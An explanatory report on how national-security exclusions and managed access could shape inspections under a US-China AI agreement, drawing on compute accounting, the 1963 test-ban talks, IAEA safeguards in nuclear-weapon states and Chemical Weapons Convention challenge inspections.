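# National-security exclusions and managed access in AI inspections of the United States and China

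## What an AI inspection checks and why states limit it

In an AI inspection, one state or an international agency (the inspecting party) checks, on site or through instruments, whether another state (the inspected state) is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. They have not agreed to any inspections, so what follows draws on proposals for AI and on the record of arms control.

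### Training, chips and thresholds

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data. The finished weights are in effect the model, so anyone who copies them has it. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the trained weights to compute an answer to a question or task. Training and inference both need specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres with cooling, fast networks and a large power supply. "Compute" is the usual word for these chips and for the calculations they perform.

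The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations its chips perform. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the largest training runs of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can therefore calculate the largest training run the site could have completed.

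A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a number of chips, above which an obligation applies. Thresholds become outdated quickly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, states that the compute used to train the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in two years, so a threshold set just below one year's largest runs soon covers many ordinary ones.

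Inspections check compute as a proxy for what models can do, and the board's reasons for this are mostly physical. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas large clusters of chips take up space, draw power and can be counted. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced chips. The proxy is imperfect. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from a training run that stays under the threshold, and that letting a finished model compute for longer on each question can add abilities without a new training run.

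### The reference agreement and its two checks

Suppose states agree to declare every training run above a threshold, and inspectors check that the declared runs are as stated and that no undeclared run above the threshold took place. This is close to a case Daley works through for the United States and China, in which both must declare large runs in advance and may not carry out undeclared ones. The reference agreement lets both sides keep building more powerful models but aims to prevent either from surprising the other with one. In Daley's version, laboratories and cloud companies keep records that would show signs of tampering, and a jointly run technical body compares these with chip inventories and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy.

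Checking a declared run is easier than finding an undeclared one. Inspectors know the place, the date and the claimed number of FLOP, and they can check the claim against the chips on site, the logs and the electricity used, though each kind of evidence has limits. Wasil and colleagues think that energy measurements can give a reasonable estimate of the computation performed, but perhaps one precise enough to catch only large violations. They also expect that a visit to a data centre will reveal an unauthorised training run only if the chips keep some form of activity log.

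Ruling out an undeclared run is much harder, because the inspected state has to prove that no such run took place. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a partial solution. The stock of chips is finite, so the more of its use inspectors can account for, the less is left for hidden runs. Suppose a state's known chips could perform 100 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and inspectors can account for 95 × 10^25. Secret training on those chips could then have used at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that is still enough for five forbidden runs, so the accounting has to be very complete before it reassures anyone. It also misses secretly produced chips, as well as runs spread over many small sites, unless inspectors count those sites too.

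### Obligations by activity and by status

The duties in the reference agreement are activity-based, meaning they apply to any state that engages in the relevant activity. Status-based duties depend on a state's legal category, such as nuclear-weapon or non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An activity-based rule appears to treat states equally because it names none of them. The same FLOP threshold applies to the United States, China, France and Kenya, and a state has a duty to declare only while it trains models above that threshold. Few states would be affected at first, since only a handful of companies have the compute for the largest runs, but that alone does not make the rule unequal. The checks can make it unequal if one state may keep inspectors out of the data centres where it would break the rule and another state with the same duty may not.

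### Why more access is not always better

Inspections that prove compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could use, so even an honest state has reason to limit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements.

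The transparency requirement is a minimum. Monitoring must be good enough that the inspected state does better by complying than by cheating in secret. The model has the following parts:

- τ is the chance that monitoring reveals a secret effort within a given period.
- λ is the chance that the effort succeeds within that period.
- k is what the effort costs.
- G is what the inspected state gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished.
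- S is the surplus that the two sides share by keeping the agreement instead of falling back on punishment.
- δ, a number below 1, is the weight that both give to the next period.

With G as shorthand for a difference that Coe and Vaynman write out in full, their condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the largest reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the inspecting party learns, in time or too late, that it should withdraw that reward. The right side is the value of cheating. As an invented example, suppose λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 50, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore. Monitoring must then detect a secret effort at least one time in three. If G doubles to 100, it must do so at least eight times in nine. A state that expects a decisive advantage from a secret training run would therefore need very close monitoring.

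The security requirement sets a maximum level of access. As access grows, the inspecting party learns more about the other side's weak points, which improves its prospects in a war or an arms race. Past a certain level, it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. An agreement is possible only if the minimum access needed for detection is no higher than this maximum. Any level of access between the two will then serve, and because the minimum never requires perfect detection, a sound agreement can include some limits on inspectors. How many it can include depends on how wide the range is.

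States can avoid the problem when they can see enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and they include the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s because spies and newspapers were very likely to notice a battleship under construction. The reference agreement is a poor candidate for such a deal. Satellites may find a data centre, but Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation alone cannot reliably verify rules on how states develop and use AI. States would therefore have to let in inspectors or instruments.

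Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows that a refusal of access does not prove a state is hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq was protecting Saddam. A refusal to open a hall in a Chinese or American data centre would be just as hard to interpret.

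### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s show the two requirements as numbers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests. Instruments could detect underground shocks from a distance but could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so the Western side asked to send inspectors to a certain number of unexplained events each year. Kennedy (1963) recalled in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had first insisted on twelve to twenty inspections and had since come down to eight to ten. By February 1963 the figure was seven, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to him jointly that the gap between three and seven reflected "two different lines of reasoning"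 (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

While Western reasoning about inspections focused on detection, the Soviet Union worried about what inspectors would expose. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In a July 1962 message, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Thompson added that Khrushchev's desire to hide Soviet weakness was probably more important. Coe and Vaynman found in cabinet papers that Britain had opposed arms inspections in the early 1930s for much the same reason, since inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had run.

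In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he passed on Kennedy's assurance that the inspections had no espionage purpose, Khrushchev compared it to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space (National Security Archive, 2003). It did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which the West had demanded inspectors.

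Daley notes that both figures, seven and three, were political judgements about tolerable doubt and did not come from seismology, so they may not be the true minimum and maximum. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors should work, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, was not even sure that Moscow wanted a ban. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he told Kennedy that Washington had considered falling back to five or six inspections, and then proposed an alternative. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places where the Soviet Union had little to hide. Moscow could keep its limit of three for the whole country and grant two or three extra inspections in those areas alone. Wiesner reckoned that this would deter secret tests about as well as a national quota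 of five or six. Nothing came of the idea, but it shows that the range between too little access and too much depends on where inspectors go as well as how often.

### How the tradeoff applies to compute

Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick and similar to permitted work, and when other secrets sit in the same buildings. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but they resemble permitted work and can share buildings with other secrets. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who asks about chip numbers, network traffic and workloads to check a threshold could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security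 work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Harack and colleagues also expect that armed forces that regard AI chips as part of their strength will not want a rival to know where all of them are.

Researchers disagree about how much room this leaves. Harack and colleagues think workable tradeoffs are likely for most of the agreements they studied, given some years of serious work on verification hardware. They reason that a check that revealed only compliance would face no tradeoff. Daley doubts that anyone can yet promise this against a hostile state, because analysts with good AI tools can infer a great deal from harmless-looking reports and may infer more from the same reports later. Fear of such inference leads a state to restrict access, the restriction leaves doubt, and critics at home use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks. The optimistic case depends on equipment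 that states have yet to build and install, so for now Daley's caution seems the safer basis for planning.

### Three ways to limit an inspection

A national-security exclusion is a clause that lets a state keep inspectors away from sites, activities or information entirely on security grounds. It is self-judged if the inspected state alone decides when to use it. Wiesner's memorandum contains a small early example, in which negotiators could choose to leave the naval base at Petropavlovsk out of the Kamchatka inspection zone. Under the reference agreement, the equivalent is a military data centre that the state leaves out of its declarations. Inspectors learn nothing about its chips, and everything those chips could compute goes into the unexplained remainder.

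Managed access lets inspectors in under agreed limits that protect sensitive items but still allow the inspectors to answer their question. How much assurance is lost depends on what the inspectors can't see. Kennedy offered Khrushchev a similar arrangement, in which the Soviet side could take any reasonable precaution against spying while the inspectors travelled to a site, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place and could freely examine a limited area. In a data centre, the limits might be a fixed route and covered screens, with the inspectors free to choose which racks of chips they count.

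States can also limit the information that leaves the site. In the 1980s American negotiators asked for inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept the same at home. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type. According to Coe and Vaynman, the sensor kept the technical details of permitted missiles hidden. A comparable device for AI would show whether a training run had stayed within its declared size, without revealing the weights or training method. Inspectors would have to trust the device, because they would have no raw data to check if they came to doubt it.

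## How nuclear-weapon states exclude national-security sites from inspection

Much of the experience with national-security exclusions comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows the five members that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their arsenals as "nuclear-weapon states". Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in its peaceful programmes. These checks, called safeguards, are mostly accounting. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, and inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and their own measurements.

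The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but all five have signed agreements that let inspectors into some civilian plants and keep them away from military work.

### Why they offered inspection

While governments were negotiating the treaty in the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and might expose trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither burden. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would accept the obligations it was asking of others, except for anything relating to its nuclear weapons programmes. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee judged in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) that the offer had been critical in winning over countries such as Germany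 and Japan.

Johnson's offer dealt with fairness between companies. Inspections under it could not verify a ban on American nuclear weapons, because the treaty imposed no such ban. Even a secret warhead factory in Texas would not have violated the treaty. The committee wrote in 2004 that the IAEA understood there was little for it to discover in the United States. Other states could tolerate a very loose exclusion because no violation was hidden at the excluded sites.

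### How a voluntary offer agreement works

In a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state opens civilian facilities it chooses to the IAEA. The United States signed its agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980. The main provision, reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public guide *IAEA Safeguards*, requires the government to give the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance". The government may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

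The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* describes how a plant gets on to the list. When a company applies for a licence to build a plant, the NRC nominates it, and federal agencies assess whether it has any direct national-security significance. If they find none, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and then, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA. This process excludes plants with military links before the IAEA is involved.

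The IAEA can then select facilities from the list, but it does not have to. It usually picks plants that trade internationally, plants where it can improve inspection methods for use in other countries, or plants that the US government has asked it to inspect. After the IAEA selects a plant, the government has 45 days to supply design information, leaving out anything classified. The two sides then negotiate what inspectors will measure, where they will put their equipment and which records they will see. The IAEA can also select a plant for reporting only, which means the operator submits accounts of its nuclear material but the plant is not regularly inspected. The NRC listed four such plants in 2020, three of them fuel factories and one an enrichment plant.

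A nuclear-weapon state can also withdraw material from safeguards if it follows the procedure in its agreement. Inspectors in the five nuclear-weapon states check only that no material has left without a declaration, whereas in non-nuclear-weapon states they are there to detect whether safeguarded plutonium has been moved into a bomb programme.

The IAEA has inspected few of the facilities on the American list. The NRC puts the list at close to 300 facilities, and the IAEA has selected about 20 of them for inspection since 1980. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) gives a figure of 18 inspections since 1980, but this probably counts facilities, because inspectors return to a selected plant many times. Twelve of the roughly 20 facilities held NRC licences, and the IAEA has selected no NRC-licensed plant since 2010. In December 2020 it was inspecting a single American facility, a storage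 vault at the Department of Energy's Savannah River site.

Senator Joseph Biden, who supported American participation, called the voluntary offer "more symbolic than real" in a statement published in the Congressional Record under the title *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency Regarding Safeguards* (2004). He noted that until 1994 the IAEA had applied safeguards to only two commercial power reactors and two fuel factories in the country. According to the Senate committee, every inspection since 1993 had taken place at the request of the United States, to safeguard material it had declared surplus to its defence needs. Such inspections are useful because they let other states confirm that this material has not gone back into weapons, but the United States decides what the inspectors confirm.

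### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a large secret weapons programme while under IAEA safeguards. Some of its undeclared installations were at the Tuwaitha research centre, very close to a reactor the IAEA was inspecting. The agency had concentrated on material that states declared and had almost never used its power to look elsewhere.

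The IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, which widens what a state tells the agency and where inspectors may go. Under the model text of 1997, a state must declare, among other things, every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, and factories that make parts for enrichment equipment, even if they hold no nuclear material. The IAEA gains "complementary access" to these places, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. For a building on a site where inspectors are already at work, the notice can be two hours or, in exceptional cases, less.

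Hirsch recounts that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain then raised the old complaint about unequal burdens, resisting American efforts to make the draft stricter, since it would not apply to the United States. President Bill Clinton ended the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures at home as fully as American treaty obligations allowed. The United States signed its own version in June 1998. It contains the full model text and two added provisions, Articles 1.b and 1.c.

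### Article 1.b and who decides

Article 1.b contains the national-security exclusion. The United States must apply the protocol and let the IAEA apply it, "excluding only" cases in which doing so would give the agency access to activities of "direct" importance to American national security. The exclusion also covers places and information "associated" with such work.

The word "associated" makes the clause broad, because a civilian laboratory may qualify through its connection to a weapons programme. The clause also applies if inspectors would merely gain access, so the government does not have to show that the access would do harm. The words "only" and "direct" narrow it. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, testified that the clause was "not a national inconvenience exception". Hirsch likewise argues that it should not be read so broadly that the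 basic duty to apply the protocol loses its meaning.

Article 1.b does not specify who decides whether the exclusion applies in a given case. The United States settled the matter in a letter that its ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, delivered to the agency's director general in April 2002. As Hirsch summarises it, the letter describes using the exclusion as a "unilateral prerogative" not open to challenge or review. It also stated that the United States intended to make "full and repeated use" of the clause. The Senate committee wrote that the United States has "sole discretion", and that the department whose activities are affected decides on its own.

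This lets the state decide for itself what to exclude, and the officials who make the decision have a strong reason to exclude sites. Keeping a harmless building off the list has few consequences for a department, whereas letting inspectors near a secret may have serious ones. Hirsch's narrow reading is a reasonable interpretation of the treaty, but the IAEA cannot enforce it.

### Effects on declarations, access and sampling

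The exclusion first applies in Article 2, which covers declarations. The United States declares an activity only if it is unclassified and the country can give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. The committee acknowledged that the United States would have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at locations in the civilian programme, and that the IAEA knew and accepted this. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, such material would be grounds for an investigation. The United States also told the IAEA that it expected questions about the completeness of its declarations to concern only civilian activities.

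When the United States leaves a location off its declaration, the IAEA also loses most of its right to visit it, because Article 5 mainly grants access to places on declared nuclear sites and to other declared locations. Article 5.c also lets the IAEA choose any other location in the country for environmental sampling. The committee wrote that the United States would use the exclusion to refuse such a visit if it decided that it would touch on national-security activities. If the United States prefers to let inspectors in, Article 1.c allows it to limit what they see on national-security grounds, a form of managed access that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have.

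Under Article 4, the IAEA must normally give a state the chance to explain an inconsistency before asking for access, but it may skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The United States told the agency that it foresaw no circumstances in which skipping the step would be necessary on American soil. It also expected the IAEA to seek access there mainly to improve its work in non-nuclear-weapon states.

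Environmental sampling involves collecting dust, soil, air or water and testing it for traces of nuclear material. Because these traces can reveal work that stopped years ago, sampling is useful in a country suspected of secret nuclear work but unwelcome at a weapons plant. The Brill letter ruled out IAEA sampling at particular locations in the current or former American weapons complex. The exclusion extends to former sites because traces there can still reveal secrets long after a plant has closed.

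### The Senate's conditions

The Senate unanimously approved the protocol on 31 March 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Passes Additional Protocol*, but attached two conditions and eight understandings. Most of these concerned protecting secrets or controlling how the government used the agreement.

Both conditions required the president to certify, before completing ratification, that certain protections would be ready within 180 days after it. The first covered regulations for using the exclusion, guidance on managed access, and security and counter-intelligence training at any declared location with direct national-security significance. The second covered studies of what inspectors might learn at each site. Hirsch notes that 180 days is also the protocol's deadline for a state's first declaration, so the protections would be in place by the time the IAEA learned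 which places it could ask to visit.

One of the understandings tied the whole agreement to the principles in the Brill letter, so the US government's own account of its rights became part of the terms of the Senate's consent. Others barred the transfer of restricted nuclear-weapons data, required the president to tell Congress if an IAEA employee caused a financial loss by leaking business secrets, and required annual reports on efforts to get other countries to adopt the protocol.

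The understanding on changes to the list of declared locations treats additions and removals differently:

- To add a location, the president must notify Congress in advance and certify that the addition will not harm national security. Congress then has 60 days in which it can block the addition by joint resolution.
- To remove a location because of its direct national-security significance, the president must notify Congress and explain the removal before informing the IAEA. Congress has no corresponding procedure for blocking it.

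The United States reviews the exclusion internally, mostly to avoid revealing too much. Nobody in the process is responsible for checking whether the government has excluded more than it needs to.

### The 2006 implementing law

In December 2006, Congress passed the law implementing the protocol, which entered into force in 2009. The law requires the government to exclude some sites that the protocol only allows it to exclude. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), the government may not declare to the IAEA, or open to inspection under the protocol, any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site of direct national-security significance. A president who wanted to show the IAEA such a site under the protocol, perhaps to encourage another state to do the same, would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

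The law's rules on sampling are stricter than those in the Brill letter, which ruled out samples at weapons-production sites. The law forbids the IAEA to take any location-specific samples in the United States unless the president reports to Congress that three requirements are met. The sampling must be necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. It must not give the agency access to anything of direct national-security significance. And the United States must either have had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA or have requested the sampling itself. Similar rules apply to sampling over a wide area, a technique the IAEA's governing board had not approved when the Senate voted.

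Congress also specified that the president may not justify sampling as "necessary" on the grounds that it would set a good example or build political support for sampling elsewhere. This is odd, because the United States had joined the protocol largely to set an example. The law allows declarations and escorted visits for that purpose, but not sampling, the technique most likely to expose hidden work.

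Other provisions bar nationals of countries that the State Department designates as supporters of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out inspections, and require US government personnel to accompany inspectors at all times. At least every five years, the president must have officials reassess the vulnerability and counter-intelligence risks of all sites open to inspection. That interval may be too long for data centres, where operators can replace the chips and change the work several times in five years.

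The U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* also forbids any visit under the protocol without US government authorisation. At privately owned locations, it bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from taking part. Congress presumably wanted to assure companies that nuclear inspections would not also be used to check their pollution or working conditions. AI companies might well ask for the same assurance about competition or copyright law.

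### "Anytime, anyplace"

At a Senate hearing in January 2004, Mark Esper, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, said the national-security exclusion allowed the United States to withhold information and turn away inspectors "anytime, anyplace". Susan Burk of the State Department argued at the same hearing that inspections in the United States would still serve a "political purpose" by showing American support for the non-proliferation system. The Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol* reports both remarks.

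Esper and Burk made largely compatible points. Esper described the legal limit of the exclusion to senators who might otherwise have feared for military secrets, and Burk explained why the agreement was still worth having. Neither suggested that inspectors would learn much about the United States. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that the administration considered an inspection under the protocol very unlikely, and that the exclusion would allow the United States to prevent one that threatened national security.

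It is hard to tell how often the IAEA has tested these arrangements. The NRC's summaries give the number of facilities listed, selected and inspected, but not the number of requests for access under the protocol. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it carries out in nuclear-weapon states.

### The agreements of the other four

China, Russia, Britain and France all have their own voluntary offer agreements and protocols. The *Hiroshima Report 2026*, a yearly survey of nuclear policy by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, shows that these differ greatly. The table draws on that survey and includes the United States for comparison.

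| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access under the state's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| Russia | One storage facility | None |
| Britain | One enrichment plant, two storage facilities | Limited |
| France | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| United States | One storage facility | Similar to non-nuclear-weapon states, but subject to Article 1.b |

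The American protocol is the most generous of the five on paper, with a long list of eligible facilities, but the IAEA inspects more at the British and French plants. French authorities counted ten inspections in 2024, which took 61 person-days and covered three sites that the agency had selected from 17 facilities. The British nuclear regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections in its annual report for that year. Both countries have large plants that enrich uranium or have separated plutonium from used fuel, and inspectors can learn more there than at a storage vault. France also accepts inspections of all its civilian nuclear material by Euratom, the European nuclear authority, as Britain did until it left the European Union.

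China's agreements give the IAEA much less. Its protocol requires it to supply certain information but gives inspectors no right of complementary access. The number of Chinese facilities under safeguards has also fallen. The Hiroshima Report (2014) lists a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant at the end of 2012. By 2017 there were two power reactors, but Hiroshima for Peace lists only one in 2018. It lists the research reactor as still under safeguards in 2021 but omits it for 2022. These lists do not show whether China withdrew the reactors or the IAEA stopped selecting them. The enrichment plant has stayed on the lists throughout, which matters more because enrichment is one of the two routes to material for a bomb.

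China has accepted foreign inspectors at a sensitive plant for many years, but only at sites it offered. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit an undeclared data centre would require more of Beijing than its agreements with the IAEA do. Washington may want something closer to direct access in the nuclear field. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The IAEA agreements cannot provide these visits because they admit the agency's staff and give neither government a right to see the other's sites.

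### What the exclusion bought

The clearest gain from the exclusion was US participation. Lugar called the exclusion crucial to US acceptance of the protocol, and the Senate probably would not have approved the protocol without it.

American participation helped to bring in other states. The Senate committee believed the US signature had been a significant factor in many early decisions to accept the protocol. Additional Protocols were in force in 39 states in March 2004 and in 144 by June 2025, the latter figure according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The American example can't account for all of that growth, since Washington and other suppliers were also pressing importers of nuclear equipment to adopt the protocol. Still, the deadlock of the 1990s suggests industrial countries would have accepted a weaker text,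 or accepted it later, if the United States had stayed out. The exclusion clause was worth granting in return for US participation, because it withheld little information the IAEA needed.

Inspections provide very little assurance about the nuclear-weapon states themselves. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material "in selected facilities" in the five states had remained in peaceful activities, apart from any that a state had withdrawn under its agreement. In the United States, that conclusion covers a single storage facility. The agency has been refining its method for working out how a state might obtain material for a bomb and which inspections would detect this. It has applied the new method to 45 non-nuclear-weapon states and will consider only later whether to use it in states with voluntary offers. This is a sensible use of inspectors because the five may legally have nuclear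 weapons.

The same reasoning would fail for the reference agreement on AI, which forbids the United States and China, like everyone else, from conducting undeclared training runs above the threshold. A secret run in an excluded military data centre would violate the agreement, and inspectors could not go there to check. Article 1.b also sets no limit on how much a state may exclude. In the earlier example, a state's chips could perform 100 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the threshold was 10^25 FLOP. If that state excluded a fifth of its chips on its own authority, inspectors could account for every other chip and still be unable to rule out twenty forbidden runs a year.

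## How managed access works inside an inspected site

Under managed access, the inspected state may keep certain things out of the inspectors' sight, but it must then help them answer their question in another way. An exclusion such as Article 1.b carries no such duty, so when the United States invokes it, the IAEA's question may go unanswered. The Additional Protocol sets out the managed-access duty in a few sentences, while the Chemical Weapons Convention sets it out in a long procedure with deadlines.

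### Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol

Article 7 applies to complementary access, the visits that the Additional Protocol added to ordinary safeguards. In the IAEA's model text, a state can ask for managed access for any of these reasons:

- to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons
- to meet requirements for safety or physical protection
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information

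If a state asks for managed access, the IAEA must agree on arrangements with it. These arrangements "shall not preclude" the agency from the work needed to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. That work includes resolving any doubt about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete.

Suppose the operator of an enrichment plant covers its centrifuges because their design would help another country build a bomb. Inspectors can still wipe nearby surfaces and test the dust for uranium enriched beyond the declared level. They learn whether the operator has broken the rules without seeing the design.

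The IAEA's model Additional Protocol does not list national security among the reasons for managed access. Under the model, a state requests managed access and then works out the arrangements with the IAEA. The United States added national security as a reason in its own version, and NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that Washington also keeps the right to decide when and where managed access applies.

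The IAEA must give the state advance written notice of its reasons for seeking access and of what the inspectors plan to do, so the state has time to prepare and knows what to cover. The state can also use its declaration to name places where it may want managed access. Its officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

Under the protocol, a state that cannot provide any access to many kinds of location outside nuclear sites must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA without delay by other means. If the agency wanted environmental samples, for example, the state might offer a neighbouring location. The protocol has no such alternative for a building on a declared nuclear site, where managed access can limit what inspectors see but the state still has to let them in.

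An obvious weakness of Article 7 is that it does not say who decides whether an arrangement still allows credible assurance. If the IAEA thinks a state has covered too much, it can keep asking to see more, and it can reflect its doubts in the conclusions it sends the state each year.

### A challenge inspection from notice to entry

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or undeclared, in another member's territory. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules from Part X of the convention's Verification Annex.

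The requesting state describes its concern to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments. The council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31 governments, vote to do so within 12 hours. The requesting state can hold back the exact location until shortly before the team travels. No citizen of the requesting or inspected state may serve on the team, but the requesting state may send an observer.

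Most of the deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, such as an airport. The table shows the latest times for a site that the state has not declared.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
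| 36 hours after arrival | The state brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state gives the team access inside |
| 84 hours into the inspection | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the boundary of the area for inspection. The requesting state must draw it at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can propose a different line, but that line must enclose the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's line becomes final. The inspected state must still provide access within the area that the requesting state drew, which limits what it gains from having its own line adopted.

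*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reports the discussions of 28 experts from eight countries who worked through an imaginary inspection. They thought a state might ask for a larger area to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings while the talks went on. A violator could also use the extra ground to hide things it had moved out of a suspect building.

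Including the 12 hours' notice, a state can have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. To address this, the convention has inspectors watch the exits once they reach the perimeter. They log and photograph departing traffic and may examine vehicles, subject to managed access, but they may not search people or private cars. In one trial at a chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums.

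Five days would be a more serious problem at a data centre. Thousands of chips are hard to move unnoticed, but an operator can delete logs or copy a model to another site without moving any hardware. Inspectors would need some way to preserve records as soon as the state received notice.

### What the state may cover

Before the team enters, site staff brief it and hand over a map, and the state can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The team then writes a plan listing the places it wants to see. The two sides negotiate access to each place, and the state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to constitutional rules on property and searches. The state may also take steps to protect national security, but not to hide a violation.

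The annex lets the state remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and stores, log off computers and turn off displays. In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Whenever the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of resolving the concern. If it covers an object or closes a room, it must try to show that nobody is using that object or room for the suspected purpose. It might, for example, lift part of the cover or let inspectors look into the room from the doorway.

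The state can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings or rooms and look only at those. In Tucker's hypothetical case, the team received access to five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, selected at random. If one room held forbidden work, the inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of finding it. If three rooms did, they would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one. Random selection is therefore more likely to detect a violation that occupies many rooms than one that occupies few.

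Several of the experts thought the method was unsuitable for a laboratory, where rooms have different purposes. It works best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. These experts suggested letting the team walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms for close inspection. The inspectors would see a little of everything and could use their judgement.

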